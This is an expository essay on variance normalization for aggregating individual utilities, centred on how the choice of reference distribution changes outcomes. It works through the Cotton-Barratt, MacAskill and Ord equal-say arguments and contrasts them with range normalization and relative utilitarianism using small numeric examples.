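# Variance normalization of individual utilities and the choice of reference distribution

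## Why utilities must be rescaled, and why variance needs a distribution

Variance normalization puts different people's preferences on a common scale so that someone can add them up. A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options she likes better. A planner who acts for several people may want to pick the option with the largest total, but each person's utilities come in a unit that has no fixed relation to anyone else's. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's numbers are equally spread out. The standard deviation depends on which options are included and how heavily each one counts. A probability distribution, called the reference distribution, supplies those weights, and the choice of distribution can affect whose preferred option the planner picks.

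There is a well-known argument for combining preferences by adding utilities, though other methods exist. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI system that would act for a whole population, presents normalizing each person's utility function and adding the results as the obvious procedure. The theorem, by the economist John Harsanyi, supports the adding. If every person and the AI system meet certain standards of rational choice, any procedure other than adding can lead the system to an option that is bad for everyone. The theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's function should have in the sum, and normalization is an attempt to set those weights.

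### What the numbers mean

Some economists, the ordinalists, wanted to give up numerical utility and keep only rankings. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, recounts that John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version in 1944, in a book with Oskar Morgenstern. Modern utility functions are usually of the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind.

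A small example shows what such a function contains. An AI system must pick one of four plans, P, Q, R and S, on behalf of two people, Ana and Ben. Their utilities are:

| Plan | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 6 |
| R | 4 | 3 |
| S | 0 | −54 |

Ana likes P best, and R lies two-thirds of the way up from Q to P. The 4 therefore means something definite about her choices: she is indifferent between getting R for certain and a lottery that gives her P with probability 2/3 and Q with probability 1/3. Ben's −54 works the same way. P lies nine-tenths of the way up from S to Q on his scale, so he is indifferent between P for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of Q and a 10% chance of S. (The expected utility of that lottery is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 54 = 0, which is his utility for P.)

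Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers like these exist for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. She can compare any two lotteries. Her preferences do not run in a circle. For any option between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her. And if she prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not reverse her preference. She then prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

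The lotteries pin down the ratios between gaps on one person's scale, and nothing else. If *u* represents Ana's preferences, so does any function

*u′*(*x*) = *a·u*(*x*) + *b*, with *a* greater than zero.

The constant *b* moves the zero point and *a* changes the unit. Ana would make the same choices, between plans and between lotteries, whether her numbers were 6, 0, 4 and 0 or 12, 0, 8 and 0.

The sum of utilities, however, depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. With the numbers in the table, the totals are 6 for P, 6 for Q, 7 for R and −54 for S, so R wins. Doubling Ana's numbers changes the totals to 12, 6, 11 and −54, so P wins. Doubling Ben's instead changes them to 6, 12, 10 and −108, so Q wins. Each of the three serious plans can therefore win without any change in either person's preferences.

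The difficulty comes only from the choice of unit, because moving a zero point doesn't change how the plans rank. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities, for example, raises every plan's total by 100 and leaves their order the same.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out that, given only two people's utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. They also observe that people very often seem able to make such comparisons in daily life. Those comparisons must rest on something besides the utility functions. A statistical normalization does without that further information by picking some statistical property of a utility function and treating it as equally large for everyone.

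### Dividing by the standard deviation

Variance is the property at issue here. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reference distribution gives to option *x*. A person's mean utility is the probability-weighted average

μ = Σ *p*(*x*)·*u*(*x*),

and her variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from that mean:

σ² = Σ *p*(*x*)·(*u*(*x*) − μ)².

The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. Variance normalization replaces *u* with *u*/σ for each person and then picks the option with the highest total. The new functions all have a variance of one. (Dividing by the variance itself, as informal accounts sometimes have it, would leave a variance of 1/σ² and would not put people on the same footing.)

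Dividing Ben's utilities by their standard deviation σ removes the arbitrary unit. Doubling his utilities also doubles σ, so *u*/σ stays the same. Every utility function that represents his preferences leads to the same choice.

One may also subtract the mean and use (*u* − μ)/σ, called the standard score or z-score. This is just for convenience, because subtracting Ana's mean lowers every plan's total by the same amount and so doesn't affect which plan wins.

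If a person is indifferent between all the options, her utility function has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be divided by its standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat this as a special case and leave the function unchanged. Because the function adds the same constant to every option's total, it doesn't affect the decision at any scale.

What the method does to two people fits into one number. Ben's relative weight is how much one unit of his original utility counts against one unit of Ana's after the rescaling. Under variance normalization it is the inverse ratio of their standard deviations:

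*w* = σ(Ana) / σ(Ben).

The system then chooses the plan that maximizes Ana's utility plus *w* times Ben's. The person with the larger spread gets the smaller weight per unit of utility.

Range normalization, the main rival, also goes by the name of the zero-one rule. It sets each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1:

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*).

Ben's relative weight is then Ana's range divided by his. Computing a range requires a list of options, and computing a variance also requires a probability for each option.

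Philosophers usually call what supplies these probabilities a measure. A measure is a function that gives each set of options a size, and the combined size of two sets that don't overlap is the sum of their sizes. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, compares it to the area of plots of land. He counts the possibility that Tim picks up a cup as larger than the possibility that he picks up a whisky-filled cup at 2am on a particular Christmas Day. When the whole space has size one, the measure is a probability measure. MacAskill notes that the variance of a function over options makes no sense without a measure, but he does not say which to use. He thinks a convincing case for any one of them would take volumes, and he prefers to rely on an intuitive grasp of how large an option is.

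The probabilities in a reference distribution are weights for calculating how spread out Ana's and Ben's utilities are. If each of four plans has a probability of 1/4, each counts for a quarter in that calculation, even if the AI system is more likely to pick some plans than others. Some proposals tie the distribution to real likelihoods, but the formula does not require it.

### A plan that nobody would choose

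Suppose first that the reference distribution gives equal probability to all four plans. Ana's mean utility is 2.5 and her standard deviation is 2.60. Ben's mean is −11.25, because his utility for S is so low, and his standard deviation is 24.77. His relative weight is 2.60/24.77, or 0.105, so the AI system counts one unit of his utility as about a tenth of a unit of Ana's.

If the distribution covers only P, Q and R, again with equal probability, Ana's standard deviation falls slightly, from 2.60 to 2.49. Ben's falls from 24.77 to 2.45, and his relative weight rises to 1.02. The totals below are in Ana's units.

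| Equal probability on | Ben's weight | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R and S | 0.105 | 6.00 | 0.63 | 4.31 | −5.66 | P |
| P, Q and R | 1.02 | 6.00 | 6.11 | 7.06 | −54.99 | R |

In the first case, Ana gets her favourite plan and Ben gets his least favourite of P, Q and R. In the second, they get the compromise.

R wins when Ben's weight *w* is between 2/3 and 4/3, P wins below that range, and Q wins above it. This is because R's total, 4 + 3*w*, exceeds P's total of 6 when *w* is above 2/3, and exceeds Q's total of 6*w* when *w* is below 4/3. The second distribution gives Ben a weight near the middle of the range. His weight under the first is so far below the range that small changes to the probabilities would not bring it inside.

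S can never win, because its total is −54*w*, which is less than Q's at any positive weight. Ana is indifferent between S and Q, Ben detests S, and both strictly prefer R to S. An AI system could remove S from the available options without anyone objecting, but whether S stays in the reference distribution determines whether P or R wins.

This happens because variance squares distances. In the four-plan calculation, S alone accounts for about three-quarters of Ben's variance, and it pulls his mean down so far that his other three plans are also a long way from it. His standard deviation therefore mostly reflects how much he dislikes S. The six units between P and Q, the only gap that bears on the actual choice, are small by comparison.

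Either calculation is defensible. Ben has more at stake across the four plans than across the three, and on one view a common scale should include everything he cares about. On another view, it is odd for him to lose influence over P, Q and R because he has a strong opinion about a plan that won't happen. The definition of variance doesn't settle which view is right, so we have to choose a distribution on other grounds.

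### From moral theories to people

Cotton-Barratt's manuscript *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013) makes the case for the method within social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The work grew out of discussions with MacAskill about what a person should do when she is unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill used the results in a chapter of his Oxford doctoral thesis under the name "variance voting". He credits the proofs to Cotton-Barratt and says he had very little input on them. In February 2020, the two published *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* with Toby Ord in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The paper's central claim is that variance is the statistic that best gives each person or theory an equal say.

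Much of the argument in the thesis and the article therefore concerns moral theories. Each theory has a choice-worthiness function, which states how strong the reasons are for each option according to that theory. The decision-maker has a credence in each theory, meaning her degree of belief that it is true. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord examine the proposal that she should maximize expected choice-worthiness:

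Σ *C*(*T*)·*CW*(*x*),

where *C*(*T*) is her credence in theory *T* and *CW*(*x*) is the choice-worthiness of option *x* according to *T*. Put people in place of theories and the number of people who share a utility function in place of credence, and the formula is the same. A person with credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another faces the same sum as a planner who acts for ten people, six of one mind and four of another.

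The arbitrary unit carries over to moral theories too. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing and total utilitarianism by the sum. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is therefore wrong under average utilitarianism, while refusing to do so is wrong under total utilitarianism. A person torn between the two theories cannot determine from either one which wrong is worse.

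MacAskill shows how an intuitive attempt to fix the exchange rate breaks down. Option A has *N* people at wellbeing 100, option B has 10*N* people at 99, and option C has 1,000*N* people at 1. Average utilitarianism puts A just ahead of B, and total utilitarianism puts C just ahead of B. B therefore looks like the sensible hedge whatever the size of *N*. Let one unit of average wellbeing count for *M* units of total wellbeing, and let the decision-maker give the theories equal credence. B then beats A only if *M* is below 890*N*, and beats C only if *M* is above roughly 0.1*N*. At *N* = 1 that requires an *M* under 890, and at *N* = 10,000 it requires one over 1,020, so no single exchange rate makes B the best choice at both sizes. (MacAskill's own figures, for *N* = 1 and *N* = 1,000, contain an arithmetical slip, and those two sizes are in fact compatible. The conclusion holds once the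 sizes lie further apart.)

The parallel is weaker for the reference distribution. A single person who is unsure about morality has one set of probabilities, while Ana and Ben may disagree about how likely various options are. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that this is a general problem for adding up people's preferences. They cite the philosopher John Broome's result that when people disagree about probabilities, no collective preference can be both coherent and faithful to the preferences everyone shares. They argue that anyone who aggregates preferences already has to fix one set of probabilities, so variance adds no new difficulty. That is a fair answer to the charge that variance is worse off than its rivals, but whoever acts for Ana and Ben still has to decide whose probabilities to use.

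## The case for variance: giving each person an equal say

Instead of variance, a planner could equalize range, or the gap between a person's average option and her best one. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli have argued that there is no reason to favour any one of these. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* responds by testing normalizations against the principle of equal say, which holds that each person should have the same influence on the joint decision. In the paper's own setting, moral theories that the decision-maker finds equally likely should have equal influence over what she does.

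The motive is neutrality. If someone is nearly certain of a moral theory, her method for handling doubt shouldn't regularly lead her to do things that are terrible according to that theory. A careless choice of unit can easily have this effect. Suppose she thinks average utilitarianism is much more likely than total utilitarianism, and she sets the exchange rate so that both assign the same value to worlds with one inhabitant. In a world of billions, the stakes are then enormous according to total utilitarianism and tiny according to average utilitarianism, so total utilitarianism determines nearly every decision despite her doubts about it. If she instead equates their values for worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every decision, even if she finds it improbable.

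Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add a more extreme case. A person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views put the same value on saving a life, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of people, because the stakes on the second view are large enough to outweigh its low probability.

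An obvious reply, which the paper takes seriously, is that you can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if a theory has little at stake in a decision, we should represent it that way. The paper's three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) limit the claim to theories that can't be compared at all. There is no fact about which of those theories has more at stake, so giving them equal say doesn't override any such fact.

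The reply is weaker when the parties are people, since it makes sense to be fair to people. But Ben may really have more at stake than Ana, and giving them an equal say would then mean deliberately ignoring that difference. The usual example is a "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that he would dominate every group decision. Some people would think it fair to scale his preferences down.

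Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make "equal influence" precise in two ways, one from geometry and one from voting theory.

### Distance from indifference

A person who is indifferent between all the plans has no influence on the decision. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 brings her closer to that position. This suggests measuring a person's say by how far her normalized utility function is from total indifference. The paper describes each theory as starting out indifferent, with an equal amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference.

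We can express this geometrically by treating a person's utilities as coordinates. With two options, a utility function is a point in a plane, and the indifferent functions form the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. With *n* options, it is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the indifferent functions (*a*, *a*, ..., *a*) still form a line. Ana's function over the plans P, Q, R and S is the point (6, 0, 4, 0).

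By Pythagoras, the squared distance from her point to an indifferent function is the sum of the squared gaps. Writing μ for her mean utility, we can split that sum in two:

Σ(*u*ᵢ − *a*)² = Σ(*u*ᵢ − μ)² + *n*(μ − *a*)².

(The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.) Only the last part depends on *a*, and it is zero when *a* = μ. The nearest indifferent function therefore gives every option Ana's mean utility, and her distance from it is

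√Σ(*u*ᵢ − μ)² = √*n* · σ.

Ana's distance is 5.20 and Ben's is 49.5. Scaling their utilities to make these distances equal gives Ben a weight of 5.20/49.5, or 0.105, relative to Ana's. Variance normalization gives the same weight when the four plans have equal probability.

The paper states that the distance equals the standard deviation, omitting the factor of √*n*. This is correct only if variance means the sum of the squared differences, as one of the paper's footnotes defines it. If variance is their average, as is usual, the distance is √*n* times the standard deviation. The omission doesn't affect the relative weights as long as everyone's utility function covers the same *n* options, because the factor then cancels out.

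Distance from indifference is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. That factor doesn't cancel when the planner averages over decisions with different numbers of options, as she must under across-situation normalization. Suppose half of her decisions offer two options and half offer eight. Ana's standard deviation is 1 in the two-option decisions and 2 in the eight-option ones, while Ben's is 2 and then 1. If the planner equalizes average standard deviations, Ana and Ben have equal weight. If she equalizes average distances, the eight-option decisions count double, and Ben gets 1.25 times Ana's weight. The idea of distance from indifference doesn't determine which average she should use.

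### Which distance?

Pythagoras's formula gives the Euclidean, or l2, distance, while the l1 distance adds up the absolute gaps, Σ|*u*ᵢ − *a*|. If more options lie above *a* than below it, a small increase in *a* shortens more gaps than it lengthens. The sum is smallest when as many options lie above *a* as below it, so *a* is the median. Equalizing this distance equalizes the average gap between an option and the median option, which is median-deviation normalization.

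The l-infinity distance counts only the largest gap. That gap reaches its minimum, half the person's range, when *a* is halfway between her best and worst options. Equalizing this minimum across people gives range normalization. The same argument therefore leads to three different methods, depending on how one measures distance.

For Ana and Ben, the weights come out as follows.

| Distance | What it equalizes | Ben's weight, all four plans | Ben's weight, without S |
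|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | standard deviation | 0.105 | 1.02 |
| l1 | mean distance from the median | 0.159 | 1.00 |
| l-infinity | range | 0.100 | 1.00 |

With any of the three distances, P wins when S is included and R wins when S is left out.

In other cases the choice of distance matters a lot, because it determines how a strong preference about one option compares with mild preferences about several. Suppose there are thousands of options. Carla rates one of them at 2 and the rest at 0, while Dev rates four of them at 1 and the rest at 0. Their Euclidean distances from indifference are almost the same, so a unit of her utility counts about as much as a unit of his. The l1 distance is 2 for Carla and 4 for Dev, which gives her twice his weight per unit. The l-infinity distance is 1 for Carla and 0.5 for Dev, which gives her half his weight per unit.

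Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer the Euclidean distance because it is the only distance that makes the space isotropic, meaning that all directions are alike. Rotating a function around the origin does not change its Euclidean length.

Isotropy is a stronger condition than treating options alike, which all three distances already do, since relabelling the options changes none of them. It also requires that a move that raises P and Q together count the same, per unit of Euclidean length, as a move that raises P alone. It's hard to see why fairness between Ana and Ben should depend on that. The analogy with spending credit doesn't justify the requirement either. If Ana spends credit separately on each option she moves, and the amounts add up, she is using the l1 distance. Under the Euclidean distance, moving two options by one unit each takes 1.41 units of credit instead of 2.

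The authors acknowledge that Euclidean distance "is not obviously correct for this space", that mathematical taste might favour any of the three, and that the argument alone isn't enough to establish variance. They claim only that it narrows the field to methods that match some natural distance, which excludes equalizing the gap between the mean and the best option, or between the mean and the worst.

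### A natural geometry for preferences

Independent evidence that preferences have a round, Euclidean sort of geometry would strengthen the case for variance. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) prove a theorem that appears to provide it. They wanted a neutral way to generate random voters for studying elections, which requires a definition of spreading voters evenly over all possible preferences.

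They treat utility functions that differ only in unit and zero point as a single point, and they leave out total indifference. They then look for a Riemannian metric on this space, which is a way of measuring lengths that is Euclidean at very small scales. Relabelling the candidates must leave all distances unchanged, and the shortest path between two people's preferences must preserve whatever they agree on. If Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her view, and both preferred one lottery to another at the start, Alice should keep that preference throughout.

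With four or more candidates, the only metric that meets both conditions, up to a constant factor, is the round metric, which measures distances along the surface of a sphere. To place a person on the sphere, one subtracts her mean utility from each of her utilities and rescales the results so that their squares add up to one. This is the same as variance normalization except for a factor of √*n*.

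The resemblance is misleading, though. The distance between two people on this sphere is an angle whose cosine is the correlation between their utilities. The angle shows how similar their preferences are and has nothing to do with how much either should count. Ana and Ben are 61 degrees apart over the four plans, and doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change that. The distance argument measures a person's say from the point of total indifference, which isn't in this space. Durand and colleagues themselves warn that their theorem "conveys no message for interpersonal comparison of utilities".

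The theorem also covers only Riemannian metrics, which excludes l1 and l-infinity distances. The result fails with three candidates, and the counterexample uses functions rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in range normalization. The theorem is weak support for variance at best, because it shows only that someone who already accepts a Riemannian geometry and wants to treat all candidates alike has little freedom left in choosing a metric.

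Treating all candidates alike makes sense in an election, but treating all plans alike is less natural because someone has to decide what counts as one plan. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two morally identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal say. They fix this by using a measure, which divides the original option's weight between its two versions and leaves both variances unchanged.

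The remedy works, and the distance argument can accommodate it. If each squared gap is weighted by the probability *p*(*x*) of its option, the distance from indifference is exactly the standard deviation under *p*, with no factor of √*n*. But this holds for every distribution *p*, so the geometry gives no reason to choose one over another.

### What a little extra weight is worth

MacAskill and colleagues find the argument from voting theory more compelling. A person's voting power is the chance that her vote decides an election, assuming that every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord adapt this to utilities by asking what happens when the planner gives a person a tiny bit more weight.

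Let *G* be the group's utility function before the change and *u* Ana's normalized function. The planner replaces *G* with (1 − *p*)·*G* + *p*·*u*, where *p* is very small. Suppose Ana prefers option X to option Y by *d* units, while the group prefers Y to X by *g* units. Her extra weight reverses the group's order if *p·d* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*g*, or roughly if *g* is less than *p·d*. So she can change the group's choice only when the two options are nearly tied, and the largest gap she can overcome is proportional to *d*. If her preference is twice as strong, she is twice as likely to change the choice.

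When she does make the difference, she gains *d*. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to *d* times *d*, or *d*².

For instance, suppose the group's margin between X and Y is equally likely to fall anywhere from −10 to 10, and *p* is 0.01. Someone who prefers X by 6 units has a probability of about 0.003 of swinging the choice, and someone who prefers it by 3 units has a probability of about 0.0015. Their expected gains are about 0.018 and 0.0045, a ratio of four to one.

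It remains to average over pairs of options. (Three-way ties are so rare that they drop out as *p* shrinks.) A person's overall chance of swinging a decision is proportional to the average absolute difference between two randomly drawn options. Equalizing that is pairwise-difference normalization. Her overall expected gain is proportional to the average squared difference, and for two independent draws this is always twice the variance:

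E[(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))²] = 2σ².

Equal chances of being decisive thus lead to pairwise-difference normalization, and equal expected gains lead to variance normalization.

The paper proves this as a theorem with two probability distributions in the background, one over which decisions arise and one over what the group wants. It needs five assumptions about them:

- In every decision, the distribution of the group's utilities is smooth (its cumulative distribution function is continuously differentiable), so exact ties have no probability of their own.
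- The chance of swinging a decision, divided by *p*, stays below a bound whose average over decisions is finite. This lets the proof average over decisions and shrink *p* to zero in either order.
- Relabelling the options leaves every probability about the group's utilities unchanged.
- The density of the group's utilities is above zero almost everywhere, so near-ties between any two options can happen.
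- The chance that an option is available in a decision doesn't depend on which other options are available.

The authors call the last three "ignorance assumptions". Let *q*(X) be the probability that option X is available. Given all five, a normalization gives everyone the same chance of swinging a decision if and only if it makes

Σ *q*(X)·*q*(Y)·|*u*(X) − *u*(Y)|

the same for everyone. It gives everyone the same expected gain if and only if it makes

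Σ *q*(X)·*q*(Y)·(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))²

the same for everyone. Both sums run over all pairs of options.

### Chances or gains

The paper favours the half of the theorem that concerns gains, because winning matters more in some decisions than in others. To a utilitarian, getting her way about a pinprick is worth far less than getting her way about a million deaths. The paper therefore calls it "more natural" to count the value of success along with its likelihood.

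The difficulty is that measuring a gain requires a unit, which normalization is supposed to supply. Each person's gain is therefore measured on her own normalized scale, the same scale the planner uses to choose. The argument depends on this condition. If we measured Ben's gain in his original units, equalizing gains would mean dividing his utilities by their variance, and doubling his original numbers would then halve his influence.

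But it does mean that the gains are equal only on a scale that the method created. A chance of swinging the decision is an ordinary probability and means the same thing for Ana as for Ben. Someone who doubts that gains can be compared between people therefore has a decent reason to equalize only the chances and accept pairwise-difference normalization. The choice would hardly matter for Ana and Ben, because Ben's pairwise-difference weight would be 0.120 over the four plans, compared with 0.105 under variance, and 1.00 over P, Q and R.

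Sher (2018) argues in *Freedom and Voting Power* that the probability of being decisive is a poor measure of voting power when there are more than two candidates. It measures power properly only in what he calls monotonic elections and otherwise gives just an upper limit. This is a bigger problem for equal chances than for equal gains, which already take into account what each swing is worth. Extra weight on Ana's true utilities can't make her worse off, though, because if it changes the winning plan, she likes the new winner at least as much as the old one.

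A better reason to prefer gains, in my view of the mathematics' natural reading aside, comes from honesty.

In *Comparing Utilities*, a post reviewing ways to combine preferences, Abram Demski points out that range normalization rewards exaggeration. A person does best by reporting everything above some threshold as perfect and everything below it as worthless. Variance normalization discourages this because extreme reports raise her variance and reduce her weight.

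The voting argument shows why. Suppose Ana reports a function *v* while her true utilities are *u*. Her chance of swinging the choice between two options depends on the gap she reports between them, and her gain depends on the true gap, so her expected gain is proportional to the covariance of *u* and *v*. If the planner fixes the variance of every report at one, that covariance is greatest when *v* is *u* rescaled, so Ana does best by reporting honestly. Under pairwise-difference normalization, her best report again has only two levels.

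Demski adds the condition that everyone must share the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are. He also cites a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that real voters don't share such beliefs and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad. This led Demski to think that range normalization is probably better in practice, though he says he didn't follow Quinn's full reasoning.

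Ben can gain by misreporting his utilities. With equal probability on all four plans, his honest report gives him a weight of 0.105, and P wins, which is worth 0 to him. Suppose he knows that S has no chance and reports it at 3 instead of −54. His standard deviation falls to 2.12, his weight rises to 1.22, and R wins, which is worth 3 to him. The lie works because the reference distribution gives S a probability of 1/4 even though nobody will choose it.

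### The distribution inside the theorem

The theorem in the voting argument supports variance under one particular reference distribution, in which each option X has weight proportional to *q*(X), the probability that it is available. Dividing each *q*(X) by the expected number of available options gives weights that add up to one, and the sum of squared differences is a constant times the variance under those weights.

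Suppose P, Q and R are always available and S is available one time in ten. S then has a share of 0.1/3.1, or about 3%, and Ben's weight is 0.24. Under the plain distance argument, which counts the four options equally, his weight is 0.105.

The proof has a gap because its final formula relies on the number of options in a decision being independent of which options they are, which isn't true in general. In the example, every decision that includes S has four options, and every decision without it has three. The number of other options affects how often a given pair ends up in a near-tie for first place, so the correct weight for a pair isn't simply *q*(X) times *q*(Y). The formula is exact if all the options are equally likely to be available, and a good approximation if no single option has much effect on the expected number of options.

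The formula also gives each option a fixed utility, whatever other options are available, although the paper's definitions allow that utility to vary. This is fine for Ana and Ben, but it leaves out moral theories on which the value of an act depends on the alternatives.

The assumption of independent availability is a bigger worry, because real options come in groups. People choose between soup and salad, or between surgery and medication, but almost never between soup and surgery. If availability is independent, soup and surgery are available together as often as their separate frequencies imply, and the difference in utility between them adds to a person's variance. Someone who finds every medical option dreadful would then lose influence over dinner because of a comparison that people almost never have to make.

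The argument depends even more on symmetry between options, which amounts to assuming that, before we know anything about the group, a plan everyone would hate is as likely to be in contention as any other. Defenders can reply that voting power has always rested on this kind of artificial ignorance, and that a rule for sharing influence shouldn't depend on guesses about what people want. That is reasonable for a constitution written in advance. But in Ana and Ben's case we know that S will never be in contention, so Ben's hatred of it will never change the outcome. If we count only the pairs of options that could end up in a near-tie, S drops out and Ben's weight is 1.02.

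### One argument or two

MacAskill and colleagues call the geometric and voting arguments "two independently plausible ways" of spelling out equal say, and they conclude that the principle strongly supports variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord are more tentative. They acknowledge that range and median-deviation normalization follow from other distances, and that pairwise-difference normalization follows from equal chances. They argue that only variance is supported by both kinds of argument, and that it follows from the most natural version of each.

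The agreement between the voting and distance arguments gives less support for variance than it seems to. In the voting argument, the square comes from multiplying the chance of making a difference by the value of doing so. In the distance argument, it comes from the decision to use Euclidean distance. The voting argument provides a good reason to measure a person's say that way, but anyone who accepts it can already conclude in favor of variance without the distance argument. For those who reject it, the remaining reason is isotropy, which has no clear connection to fairness.

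The two arguments also support different variances. The plain geometric argument weights all options equally, while the voting argument weights them by availability. These weightings match only when every option is available equally often. A planner who accepts both arguments still doesn't know whether Ben's weight should be 0.105 or 0.24.

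## The case for fixing each person's best and worst option instead

Range normalization does not require a reference distribution, because Ana's best and worst plans are the same however probable each plan is. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for adding up utilities on the resulting 0-to-1 scale. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, one of which variance normalization violates.

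Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, interpret a difference on this scale as the amount of probability a person would be willing to give up. R stands at 2/3 on Ana's scale, so moving from R to P is worth as much to her as an increase of 1/3 in the probability of getting her best plan instead of her worst. Ben's differences can be read the same way. This interpretation does not show that going from worst to best matters as much to Ben as to Ana, which is an assumption built into the scale.

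### Weakening Arrow's condition

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet several reasonable-looking conditions at once. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows how much this excludes. Suppose one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. If α is close to 1, the third option is nearly everyone's favourite, and if α is close to 0, it is nearly everyone's least favourite. Arrow's condition forces society to rank the three options the same way in both cases. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed this insensitivity to how strongly people prefer things. Their conditions, in plain words, are roughly these:

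- People and society both have preferences of the von Neumann-Morgenstern kind.
- If everyone is indifferent between all options, so is society.
- Society is not indifferent whatever people want, and it doesn't work against a person when nobody else cares.
- When a person comes to favour an option, society's preference doesn't move the other way.
- Small changes in people's preferences lead only to small changes in society's. (The exact version is intricate, because an earlier impossibility theorem rules out the simple one.)
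- Swapping people's preferences among them changes nothing.
- Redundant options make no difference.

The last condition, independence of redundant alternatives, replaces Arrow's independence condition. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same lottery over the other options.

### An option that adds nothing

Suppose a planner acting for two people, Eve and Finn, can choose plan K, L or M. Someone then suggests a fourth plan, N, which both Eve and Finn value exactly as much as a lottery that gives K with probability 3/4 and L with probability 1/4. The totals below are in Eve's original units, and the variances are calculated with equal probability on every available plan.

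| Plan | Eve | Finn | Total under range | Total under variance, without N | Total under variance, with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 2 | 12.00 | 12.08 | 12.29 |
| L | 1 | 10 | 11.00 | 11.41 | 12.43 |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| N | 7.75 | 4 | 11.75 | – | 12.32 |

Under variance normalization, adding N to the options changes the winner from K to L. Yet N gives nobody a new possibility, because the planner could already have offered everyone something just as good by drawing lots between K and L.

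This happens because N lies exactly at Finn's mean. It adds nothing to the sum of his squared distances from the mean, but the planner now divides that sum by four instead of three, so his spread shrinks. N lies about three units above Eve's mean, so her spread shrinks less. Finn's weight rises from 1.04 to 1.14, passing the 1.125 at which L overtakes K.

Adding a redundant option doesn't change anyone's weight under range normalization. The value of a lottery lies between the values of the best and worst options in it, so a redundant option never becomes anyone's new best or worst, and Finn's weight stays at 1.

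The planner can handle duplicates, the simplest redundant options, by dividing the original's probability between the copies, but a similar division doesn't work for N. If the planner takes N's probability from K and L in the ratio of three to one, both means stay the same, but Eve's variance falls by a larger proportion than Finn's. The only general solution is to give redundant options zero probability.

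### Why the condition leads to range

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) give a much simpler derivation, which makes it easier to see how much the redundancy condition contributes. They begin with the Pareto axiom, which says that society must adopt any preference that at least one person holds and nobody opposes. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is then a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights. If we write each utility function on the 0-to-1 scale, we only need to find the weights.

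Under their next axiom, separability, the rate at which the planner trades Eve's interests against Finn's depends only on what Eve and Finn want. If there are at least three people, it follows that Eve's weight depends only on her own preferences.

Suppose everyone except Eve is indifferent between three options, which she ranks as best, middling and worst. The middling option is redundant, because some lottery over the other two is as good to her, and everyone else is indifferent. So moving it up or down her scale mustn't change her weight. But her weight doesn't depend on other people's preferences, so the same is true when they do care about these options. We can turn any utility function on this scale into any other by moving one option at a time, always leaving some option at 1 and another at 0. Eve's weight must therefore be the same whichever of these utility functions she has. If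 we treat people alike, everyone's weight must then be equal.

Variance normalization with a fixed reference distribution meets every other requirement in this argument. It respects unanimous preferences, sets Eve's weight from her own utilities, and treats people alike. On these terms, the choice between range and variance depends on whether redundant options should matter.

But the redundancy condition isn't enough by itself. Brandl describes a rule that satisfies it and gives each person a weight that depends on which option maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Separability excludes that rule.

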